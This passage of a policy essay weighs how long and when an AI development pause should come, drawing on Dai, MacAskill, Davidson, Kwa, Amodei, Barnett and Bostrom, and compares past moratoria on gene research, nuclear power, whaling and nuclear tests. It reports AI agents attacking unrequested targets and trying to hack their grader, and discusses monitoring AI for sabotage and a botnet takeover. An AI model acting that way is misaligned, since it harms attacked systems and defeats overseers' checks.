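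Dai's definition of success is much stricter, because it excludes futures that lose most of their potential value. MacAskill is also pessimistic by that standard, and has put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5–10% of what it could be. If success requires solving four problems, each with even odds, its chance is about 6%, so MacAskill's estimate could fit the part of Dai's curve where returns are still rising. The match is loose, because an expected value of 6% could also describe a future certain to reach only 6% of its potential.

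The example also assumes that the problems are independent. If one scientific advance or one competent government would solve all four, the curve is closer to the one for a single problem, and returns fall from the start.

Another of Dai's reasons is that people might become more intelligent during a long pause. He imagines successive generations of enhanced people growing up, each able to speed up the work greatly. Children born in the first year of a pause would need about two decades to become researchers, so they could add nothing during a pause of a few years but might add a great deal during one of forty years if the enhancement worked.

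He also thinks there may be a threshold at which humanity understands its situation well enough to make a nearly ideal decision about AI, such as keeping development paused until the overall risk is acceptable. The last bit of progress before that threshold would be enormously valuable, but because nobody knows when it would come, its expected value is spread across all the years in which it might. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the next 40 years, each year has a 2.5% chance of containing it, and the fortieth year, judged in advance, is worth no more than the first.

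MacAskill points out that a longer pause is only one way to get more work done. People could also prepare AI systems to start on these problems months earlier, and make sure the most important decision-makers take the results seriously. Dai worries that this could backfire, because human judgement is currently the only way to tell whether such work is good, and impressing the judges may be easier for an AI than making real progress.

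Dai is right that his case for a long pause does not depend on the shape of the curve, because returns can diminish for decades and still outweigh what is lost by waiting. MacAskill has the stronger argument about where to put effort now, because the first extra year is much easier to get than the eleventh. Even in Dai's four-problem example, the first year is worth more than half as much as the best year.

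### Pausing now or later

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, would choose an international pause two years from now over one today. He thinks a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI is capable enough to help substantially with the problems. If so, a six-month pause then would be worth a five-year pause now. Bostrom's model includes a similar burst of progress once researchers have the finished system to study.

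Davidson thinks the opportunity to pause is limited. If developers or governments can stop for only so long before less responsible rivals catch up, he argues, they should stop when the time is most useful. He believes a pause shortly after GPT-4's release, roughly what the 2023 open letter asked for, would have achieved almost nothing useful. He calls these views very tentative, and he supports efforts to bring a pause closer because the world may well need one in two years.

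Dai asked why there could be only one pause, since stopping now would create the institutions and the precedent for stopping again. An early pause could also change what later AI systems are good at. AI is easiest to train on tasks with plenty of data or quick feedback, and philosophy and long-term strategy have neither. Dai feared that without an early pause to work on this, the AI available for a later one would be excellent at mathematics, programming and persuasion but poor at the questions that matter most. It might even set back philosophy and strategy by producing convincing arguments for bad ideas.

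Davidson expects AI to help more with philosophy than with experimental science, because philosophers do not have to wait for laboratory results. He concedes that an AI that cannot do philosophy properly will not speed it up. He also sees a political danger in stopping early, because people may be less willing to agree to a second pause if they notice that nothing useful came out of the first.

His tenfold estimate makes this political effect very important. Suppose the two pauses would be equally long and the later one would do ten times as much good. Pausing now would then have no net benefit if it lowered the chance of the later pause by ten percentage points, and twice the benefit if it raised that chance by ten points. Neither Davidson nor Dai has evidence on which way the effect would go, so even if the tenfold figure is right, it is not enough to decide whether to pause now.

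Davidson also suspects that a steady slowdown is better than a full stop that causes the same total delay. In a slowdown, researchers can deal with problems as they appear in each new system, and they can also make AI better at philosophy.

### How well people use the time

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks that good management would matter much more than length in a late pause imposed by governments. He would rather have one year managed by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, than three years managed by the average head of an AI lab.

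Kwa's reason is that AI systems would do most of the safety research during such a pause. The managers would have to choose which systems to trust, monitor them for sabotage and interpret ambiguous evidence about their safety. They would also have to prevent the theft of new advances, because a rogue developer with a stolen system could force the pause to end. As the managers learned more, they could gradually allow more capable systems to take part. Kwa expects safety research to go more than ten times faster under good management than under bad. He thinks making a pause ten times longer would take an immense amount of political will and diplomacy.

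He illustrates the managers' choice with three imaginary AI systems, each faster and more dangerous than the last. The first two columns of figures in the table are his, and the other two follow from them if making AI safe takes 40 years of research at the present speed.

| System | Speed of research | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 times faster | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
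| Middle | 20 times faster | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| Strongest | 40 times faster | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

These figures support both a longer pause and better managers. Managers with only one year must use the most dangerous system to finish the work, while four years would let them use the safest one, at less than a fifth of the total risk. A badly managed team that worked at a tenth of the speed would need 40 years even with the safest system, and its total risk of nearly 8% would be higher than in either of those cases.

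One critic expected everyone to die immediately after any fixed-length pause that began when AI was already powerful enough to help with safety research. On that view, the pause only postpones the disaster, so a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause, whoever is in charge. Someone else preferred one year of research with nearly superintelligent AI to a hundred years with current systems. Both were guessing how much reliable safety work an advanced AI could do, and Kwa's argument also depends on the answer.

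Kwa listed several ways he could be wrong. People may have to do the safety research themselves because the results are too hard to check. Or AI may become dangerous before it speeds up research much, in which case the pause has to come early. He thought the evidence mostly ruled out this second possibility, since AI systems were getting better at programming and mathematics faster than they were becoming misaligned or skilled at covert sabotage. The critic replied that we can learn little from today's harmless systems about a future system that could double the speed of the most important research.

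### Amodei's year or two

By September 2026, Amodei, the head of one of the leading AI companies, thought the time had come when slowing down would be useful. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that "even an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He wants to slow progress rather than halt it, as he did in his November essay.

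He thinks that pausing made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models offer almost endless material for learning how to build AI well and what can go wrong. This agrees with Davidson's view that time becomes more valuable as AI improves.

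Two developments persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown now. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance.

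Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could use a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident weakens Kwa's reassurance that misalignment is growing more slowly than useful skill, but one incident can't establish a trend.

The forecast helps explain why a year or two would seem like a lot to Amodei. If critical capabilities are six to twelve months away, one or two more years would make the remaining time two to five times as long, which is 1 to 2.3 doublings on MacAskill's logarithmic scale. If those capabilities were ten years away, the same benefit would require at least ten more years.

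According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would have companies use the time to run their operations more reliably and improve the alignment of their models. They would also do more testing and make progress on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how to use the technology.

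These are good reasons to want more time soon, but they do not show that two years would be enough. The limit is partly geopolitical. The Indian Express reports that Amodei does not want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, so its length depends on the American lead, much as in a surgical pause. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, since his company is preparing to sell shares to the public. He says a slowdown that binds every leading developer would give them time for safety and let them keep their commercial advantage.

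Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. Part of the disagreement is about how much safety is enough. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, it falls to 5% after two years, which is a great reduction, but reaching 0.5% would take more than five years. If the risk halves only once a decade, it is still 17.4% after two years, and both Amodei's claim and his timetable are wrong.

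Gaining even one year would take stronger measures than those Amodei has proposed since. In November he suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones. Lifland and his colleagues modelled the effect, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Their median estimate was a delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research, and of three and a half to five months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. For the 14-day period that Anthropic has agreed to try, they estimated delays of about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

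## Arguments that a temporary moratorium would never be lifted

Every estimate so far assumes that somebody restarts development once the extra time has served its purpose. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, thought that perhaps nobody would. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. He expected a pause with no dependable end to be much worse, and probably harmful overall. He feared that campaigners for a pause would make such a pause more likely.

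### What Barnett predicted

Barnett put the chance at between 10% and 50% that legal restrictions with no fixed, predictable expiry date will delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world that left developers alone. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thought.

The estimate covers a halt that delays advanced AI by fifteen years and then ends, so it isn't the chance of a permanent ban. It also covers the moratorium Yudkowsky wants, which has no end date to extend, so it doesn't give the odds that a six-month or two-year pause turns into something longer. When a commenter took Barnett to be calling that very likely, he answered that he found it only somewhat plausible.

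He described three routes to such a halt. Governments could write it into law from the start. They could declare a temporary pause and keep extending it, much as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 grew into a phase-out. Or they could make the rules so strict that building advanced AI stays legal but nobody manages to do it.

Barnett expects a temporary moratorium to be extended by default. A new AI system might hide its intentions, and he sees no way to prove that it is safe. If governments demand proof before development can restart, he doubts that companies could supply it within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without an incredible breakthrough in interpretability. He adds that governments may hesitate to end a long halt because they fear a sudden jump in capabilities afterward.

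A demand for agreement could be as hard to meet as a demand for proof. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, for example, makes broad scientific agreement a condition for lifting the prohibition it calls for. Barnett thinks a large share of people will always say there hasn't been enough safety research, because people differ in how much risk they accept and how dangerous they think AI is. He doesn't expect complete consensus until perhaps long after the technology is in use.

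Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that lasts until development "can proceed without these risks". The risks they name include human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. They clearly don't intend a permanent ban, but a strict reading of their condition would keep the halt in place forever, because no amount of research will reduce the risk of malicious misuse to zero.

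David Manheim, who wants strong restrictions to last indefinitely, replied that such restrictions don't mean giving up on AI. Research would continue during the halt, and experts could approve particular systems shown to be safe. He compared this to banning nuclear tests while studying nuclear power in laboratories. Barnett said he would be happy with lasting rules against dangerous AI if anybody knew how to write them. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about the standard of evidence. Development can resume if Manheim's experts accept strong but incomplete evidence, but if they insist on rigorous proof, his permanent rules could become the third of Barnett's routes.

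Barnett also worried that people with other aims, such as protecting jobs or keeping things as they are, would hijack a pause. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), sees such a coalition forming in the United States around a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Its supporters worry about jobs, the environment and the concentration of wealth, and nearly all of these causes have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does. Leicht doubts that the bill will pass, but his account makes Barnett's fear more plausible. Even if a breakthrough in safety research satisfied those worried about catastrophic risk, people worried about unemployment would have as much reason as before to keep a ban.

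In a later post, Barnett put more weight on what people alive now would lose from a delay. He objected that the usual case for a pause treats almost any delay as justified if it slightly lowers the chance that humans lose control.

### Why leaders might keep putting it off

In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways a pause could continue even if nobody wants it to last forever. The first is procrastination. People often give far more weight to what happens now than later, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of the cold water. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge postpone it, and they do the same when the new date comes.

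Suppose safety research has stalled and the risk from launching is stuck at 5%. At Bostrom's death rate, 2.5% of people would die during another year's wait, and the risk would not fall, so launching now is better. But a leader who gives double weight to today's dangers compares 10% now with 7.5% next year (the same 5% risk plus the deaths in between) and decides to wait. The comparison is the same a year later, so the leader waits again. The delay ends only if research resumes and brings the risk below about 2.5%.

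The second mechanism can operate even if decision-makers are consistent. The people who control the decision may always be neither very old nor very sick, and so able to tolerate a wait of decades. By the end of that wait, a new cohort has taken over and has its own reasons to wait.

In Bostrom's basic formula, though, a change of leaders doesn't restart the wait. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with sixty years left to live would want to launch once the risk had fallen to 13%, and so would a successor with sixty years left. The wait grows only if each cohort sets a stricter standard than the one before. That could happen if people came to care more about future generations or started to live longer. Someone with a hundred years left would wait until the risk had fallen to 8%.

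Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless procrastination, because a rival would go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

### Who imposes the halt

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who can end it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, and the risk is lowest when a front-runner uses up its lead by pausing, because even if the first competitor to catch up also agrees to stop, more companies will eventually reach the same level. But such a pause is also very short, since he puts current leads at a few months.

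A moratorium imposed by a national government can last longer, and is more likely to last too long. Bostrom thinks officials who stop development for practical reasons can restart it when those reasons no longer apply, but restarting will be much harder if the halt comes from a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A government could instead allow development that meets a safety standard, but Bostrom expects that sensible criteria would be hard to write precisely enough.

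An international prohibition is the most at risk of becoming permanent, because if it were tightly enforced, nobody anywhere could continue developing AI. Bostrom sees less danger in a limited agreement. For example, if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems came within reach, both could suspend large training runs for a set period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

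### Enforcing a ban as training gets cheaper

A long ban also has to stop more and more people as computation gets cheaper. Barnett estimated that about 10²⁴ operations, his rough figure for what a human brain needs, should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, and that this much computation cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the price of chips elevenfold, ordinary progress in hardware would cancel the increase in seven to ten years.

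Algorithms improve faster and are harder to police. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could match the leader in a little over two years.

The table extends this calculation. The last column shows how small a cluster inspectors would need to detect after ten years if the ban initially covered clusters of 100,000 chips and the chips didn't improve. The bottom row is a hypothetical case in which the ban slows research on algorithms to a third of its usual speed.

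| Computing power needed halves every | Project with 10% of the leader's power catches up in | Project with 1% catches up in | Smallest cluster to detect after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | A single chip |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 3 chips |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years | About 260 chips |
| 24 months | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | About 3,100 chips |

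Nobody knows whether these trends would continue for a decade, especially during a ban. Still, inspectors could find 3,100 chips, but finding three would mean searching private homes. Barnett expects that stopping algorithmic progress would also require a worldwide police force to suppress what people normally regard as free speech. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that a halt of more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. He fears that the distrust and corruption it created would outlast the ban.

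Carlsmith also finds the necessary surveillance frightening, but he thinks a large coalition could control computing power with reasonable confidence for at least a few years, and perhaps for quite a bit longer. The enforcement argument is therefore much stronger against a thirty-year ban than against a three-year pause.

One commenter under Barnett's post expected a moratorium to rely heavily on strong norms, together with treaties and monitoring of specialised hardware. Barnett doubted that a taboo would be enough, because AI is software, so a single rich violator could train a system once and others could copy it.

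Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, replied that even if an endless pause would require global totalitarianism, people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause first. If he is right, the growing burden of enforcement is a reason to expect the ban to end. Barnett countered that totalitarian rule is plausible because about 26% of people already live in closed autocracies. This figure shows that states can become totalitarian, but not that rival states would accept a common police force to enforce an AI ban.

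### Whether rivalry would end it

Barnett compared an AI ban to a high minimum tax on capital. Governments would gain from such a tax, but tax havens survive because a country that undercuts the rest attracts their money. A country that broke an AI ban might become far richer than any tax haven. One reader objected that dictators, who work constantly to stay in power, wouldn't want to lose it to a superintelligence. On that view, AI is more like a biological weapon, which also endangers the country that makes it. Barnett replied that governments may not agree about the danger, and that one successful defector would be enough to defeat the ban.

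Carlsmith gives an example in which two rivals could both want to keep an agreement. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if both go slowly. If you expect the other side to rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that. Such a halt could last without much policing for as long as both governments believed these estimates. But it would become less stable as safety research succeeded, because a lower risk makes breaking the agreement more tempting.

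Governments may never establish a moratorium that could become permanent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) argues that distrust undermines even a narrow, conditional slowdown, since Washington would need to confirm that Beijing was complying and Beijing would have to stop while American companies were ahead. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats an older argument that a moratorium works only if every government and every firm in the computer industry obeys it. These are equally good reasons to doubt that a global ban would last forever and that a two-year pause would hold.

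### Whether a very long halt would be the lesser harm

Some advocates want a halt of several decades anyway. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They would first use genetic engineering to produce people smarter than today's geniuses, who would then work on making AI safe. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, so such a halt would probably last beyond Barnett's ten-year mark by design. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that any real ban would have too many gaps to prevent superintelligence forever.

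Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little to lose from a ban that never ends. Suppose a pause halves the risk of extinction but might become permanent. The table shows the highest chance of permanence at which the pause is still worthwhile, depending on how good life under a permanent ban would be.

| Risk without a pause | Risk after the pause | Permanent ban as bad as extinction | Permanent ban half as good as success |
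|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | Any |
| 95% | 47.5% | 90% | Any |

Bostrom's basic formula is close to the harsher view of a ban, since it values 40 more years of life at only about 3% of 1,400 years. Someone who shares this view and puts the risk at 20% should refuse a pause that would halve it if the pause has more than an 11% chance of becoming permanent. If they put the risk at 95%, they should accept almost any pause that would halve it.

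Barnett says that even a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe, if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. When Daniel Kokotajlo pressed him, he put the chance of human extinction within a century at about 65% if AI systems cared nothing for people, and at perhaps 25% if some cared or all cared a little. But he expects ordinary training to produce AI that does care about people. His opposition to a long pause depends more on that expectation than on any political forecast.

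### Whether a halt can become permanent and also collapse

Opponents of a pause often warn both that it would never end and that it would collapse. Belrose, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, calls her opposition "disjunctive". She thinks a global pause that achieves its advocates' aims is unlikely, and that if it did happen, enforcing it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. These warnings are compatible because a pause could be permanent only if its enforcement kept working, and would collapse if enforcement failed.

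But the two dangers depend on opposite outcomes, so they shouldn't both count in full. If a global pause has only a 10% chance of holding, the danger of tyranny from strict enforcement should get 10% of its full weight, and the danger of a disorderly restart should get 90%. An opponent who becomes more confident that a pause would collapse should worry less that it would become permanent.

Leicht expects that if only the United States stopped, computing power, money and talent would move abroad. The American ban could then stay in place because nobody dared to lift it, while other countries built the systems it was meant to prevent. Competition would put pressure on Congress to lift the ban, but Congress might act only after the United States had lost its lead.

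The same global regime could face both dangers over time. If a ban has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 60% chance of surviving for ten years but only an 8% chance of surviving for fifty. For the ban to have even odds of lasting a century, the yearly chance of breakdown would have to stay below 0.7%, although cheaper training would keep pushing it up. A halt that meets Barnett's ten-year definition is therefore much more likely than a permanent one, and most halts that outlast the first decade would later break down.

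In the worst scenario, governments impose a strong ban and keep extending it because no moment seems right to lift it. Meanwhile, training becomes cheaper. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes an extreme case in which the halt lasts until people can run dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern what follows. Each extension would then use up some of the time governments had left to manage the restart.

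## How past moratoria in science and industry ended

To support his warning, Barnett says that some past moratoria on technology ended quickly, while others hardened into indefinite bans. His examples of the first kind include a voluntary halt to some genetic engineering in 1974 and an American pause on funding risky virus research in 2014. His examples of the second are the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the many national moratoria on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes. He cites Germany's reactor moratorium of 2011 to show how governments can extend a short pause.

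This scheme leaves out moratoria that break down and doesn't explain why some halts end and others don't. Four of Barnett's cases and the ban on commercial whaling suggest that the official reason for a halt matters less than who has the power to end it.

### Genetic engineering restarts in steps

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and called the result *recombinant DNA*. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The committee set no end date, but asked scientists to wait until they understood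 the hazards better or had found ways to stop the organisms from spreading.

The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. About 150 people attended, most of them biologists. They agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions that matched its likely danger, but that the riskiest experiments should stay on hold. The halt had lasted about seven months. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, issued rules that its grant holders had to follow.

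Those rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at an open bench to sealed laboratories with airlocks. They also set three levels of biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. More dangerous experiments needed more of both, and NIH forbade a few experiments. From 1978 it relaxed the rules in stages, as evidence grew that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

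When recombinant DNA work restarted, nobody had proved it was safe. Much of the evidence came later, from research done under containment. The biologists never set themselves the standard of proof that Barnett expects would delay an AI restart. They were also judging their own work, which they wanted to continue.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, stopped the riskier experiments there for three months, and later added three more. A panel of residents who were not specialists in the field studied the question at the council's request. They recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. The council did extend a fixed term, as Barnett would expect, but the halt ended after seven months.

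### Virus research restarts, then stops again

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new abilities, and some of it makes viruses more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might start. On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped funding projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily transmitted between mammals through the air. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, safety incidents at government laboratories had led officials to reconsider the risks.

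The funding pause on gain-of-function research had no end date either. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy for such research, which the US health department, HHS, describes as the pause's explicit goal. HHS published its framework on 19 December 2017, three years and two months after the pause began, and NIH lifted the pause the same day (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, NIH, 2017).

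The framework required officials to weigh the risks and benefits of a dangerous project before funding it, but it didn't declare the research safe. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the change, though some thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. There was no rush to restart, and HHS reported that only three projects had gone through the new review, including two that the pause had stopped.

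On 5 May 2025, after the earlier pause had ended, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research. Revised oversight rules, written under the previous administration, were due to take effect the next day. Like the earlier pause, the suspension was to last at least until officials had written a new policy. The order gave them 120 days, and they missed that deadline in September 2025.

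In both 2014 and 2025, the government made the restart depend on writing a set of rules. Officials can meet that condition without settling the scientific argument, which makes a permanent halt less likely. But a new government can reject its predecessor's rules, so an AI developer's permission to resume might last only until the next election.

### Germany's three months

Three days after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 11 March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on a recent law extending the working lives of Germany's 17 reactors. The government also took the seven oldest reactors offline. An eighth was already shut because of technical faults. Officials would use the three months to review the safety of every plant.

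The Reactor Safety Commission, a body of technical experts, found that Germany's nuclear plants were fairly robust and gave no technical reason to close them all at once. An ethics commission, which included politicians, church leaders and academics, recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. The government followed the ethics commission, and on 30 June 2011 parliament voted by a large majority to close the eight idle reactors for good and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis, parliament gave the last three reactors a few extra months, and they shut down on 15 April 2023.

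Germany's three-month pause led to a permanent ban, but it seems to give Barnett's warning only limited support. Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, which would have closed the last reactors in the early 2020s. Merkel's government did not extend the reactors' lives until late 2010, when it added an average of twelve years. The moratorium suspended that extension, and the new law put Germany back on roughly its old timetable.

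The pause probably still made a difference. Two weeks into the pause, voters in the state of Baden-Württemberg ended almost 58 years of rule by Merkel's party. The Greens, who had opposed nuclear power for decades, led the winning coalition. By June, keeping the old reactors closed was much easier politically than turning them back on. Even so, the German case mostly shows that a pause is likely to become permanent if a large, organised movement already wants a ban.

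The utilities fought the phase-out in court but didn't prevent it, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

### Whaling misses its review date

The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate the hunting of large whales, voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. The Commission gives two of the reasons in *The 'moratorium'*: members couldn't agree on catch limits because the data were too uncertain, and they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

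The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018) contains the decision, which sets all commercial catch limits at zero for the first season "and thereafter". The decision also commits the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider other limits. Many supporters described the halt as temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) reports that, a year before the vote, the British delegation wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Morishita works for a Japanese fisheries institute and favours whaling, but the wording of the decision supports him on this point.

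The whaling ban had a 1990 deadline for review, but it stayed in force if members failed to agree. Setting any catch limit above zero required three-quarters of the votes. In July 1990, the commission put the next season's dates into its tables, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1990). The Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported a compromise that seemed to bring commercial whaling a step closer and might lift the ban the following April, but the commission was still updating the dates in its tables in 1998.

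#### Why nobody used the new catch limits

The commission's scientists had meanwhile done what the text asked, spending more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches from poor data. It allowed for large errors in past catch reports and for environmental disasters that might suddenly kill many whales. Morishita cites Doug Butterworth, a fisheries scientist on the committee, who said almost every fishery in the world would have to close under the same rules. Some stocks, including some of minke whales, were abundant enough to pass anyway.

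The committee unanimously recommended the method in 1992 and finished the remaining technical work in 1993. Several delegations praised the method, but the commission did not adopt it. Philip Hammond, the committee's British chair, resigned, writing that the commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science". The commission accepted the method a year later but refused to use it until members had also agreed on an inspection system.

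That was a sensible demand, because safe limits are useless if whalers ignore them. The Soviet Union had falsified its catch reports for decades, as Russian scientists revealed in the 1990s. But talks on inspection ran from 1994 to 2006 without success. Governments argued about how many foreign observers to put on ships, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay.

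In 2004 the chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a staged resumption. The ban would end on a set day, and for about the first five years countries could hunt only in their own waters. Critics found the checks too weak and objected to tying the inspection scheme to the end of the ban. A year later Japan proposed its own plan to lift the moratorium. It got 23 votes, with 29 against and 5 abstentions, far short of the three-quarters needed. By 2006 the commission's working group had declared an impasse.

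Morishita blames the opponents of whaling, who he says added a new condition whenever the whaling countries accepted one. He reports that the opponents blamed the whaling countries for resisting international observers and refusing to share the costs. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, treats the outcome as a shared failure. Its *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) says that governments could not agree on a scheme and that the commission has twice reaffirmed the moratorium.

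Morishita's explanation is one-sided but at least partly right. In 1994 the commission banned commercial whaling around Antarctica regardless of how many whales lived there, which shows that many members wanted to stop the hunt for reasons that didn't depend on whale numbers. A working inspection scheme would have removed one of their best remaining arguments for the ban. Barnett fears that an AI pause could be hijacked in the same way.

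The three-quarters rule protects the status quo against both looser and stricter limits on whaling. In 2006 a one-vote majority declared the moratorium no longer necessary, but the declaration had no legal force. A 2010 compromise that would have accepted some whaling for ten years in return for smaller catches also failed. In October 2026 Antigua and Barbuda's attempt to open a path back to commercial whaling ended without a vote (Kessler, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). At the same meeting, a proposal for a new whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of three-quarters (Rhein-Zeitung, *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, 2026).

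#### Countries that didn't comply

The whaling treaty lets a government escape a new rule by objecting in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Norway still hunts whales under its objection, and Russia has kept the Soviet Union's. Japan withdrew its objection in 1987 and 1988 but went on killing whales under permits for scientific research, which the treaty also allows.

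Iceland never objected to the ban, but it left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it. Eighteen governments protested. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018) dates Iceland's return to whaling to 2006.

Japan left the international whaling convention on 1 July 2019 (Lent, 2019, *Withdrawal of the Government of Japan from the International Convention*). It promised to set its own quotas with the Revised Management Procedure, the commission's method for restarting whaling safely. The method therefore came into use only after Japan had left.

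These exits did not end the ban, in part because whaling is no longer very profitable. Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because of weak demand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). It resumed in June 2026, but its government plans a bill that could permanently end commercial whaling there. A country that left an AI moratorium would probably have a much more profitable product to sell.

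### The nuclear test moratorium collapses

On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests from 31 October, and invited the Soviet Union to talks in Geneva on a permanent ban, as Time reported. The suspension was for one year, and Britain joined it. The Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. The three countries had no treaty or inspectors.

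Shortly before the one-year testing moratorium was due to end, Eisenhower extended it by two months so that the talks could continue. Time reported that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, both objected. He let the term expire at the end of December 1959, saying that the United States was free to test again but would announce any resumption in advance. The halt lasted another twenty months with no end date, and it depended only on each side's restraint. Barnett is therefore right that a fixed-term pause can turn into an indefinite one.

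#### Inspectors, spies and the French

The Geneva talks stalled over how to detect cheating. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on distant instruments, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union had accepted such visits in principle in 1957 but would not say how many it would allow, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) suggests that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated Soviet nuclear strength.

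In February 1960 the United States offered to start with a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviet Union refused. In May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and had carried out three more tests by the end of April 1961. Soviet officials complained that an American ally was testing while they held back, and warned that they might resume. This may have been an excuse, but they could use it because the moratorium left out a country that was about to acquire the technology.

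Support for the halt was also weakening at home. The weapons establishments had pushed from the beginning to resume testing, according to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011). By July 1961, Americans favoured testing by two to one in a Gallup poll cited in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

#### One day's warning

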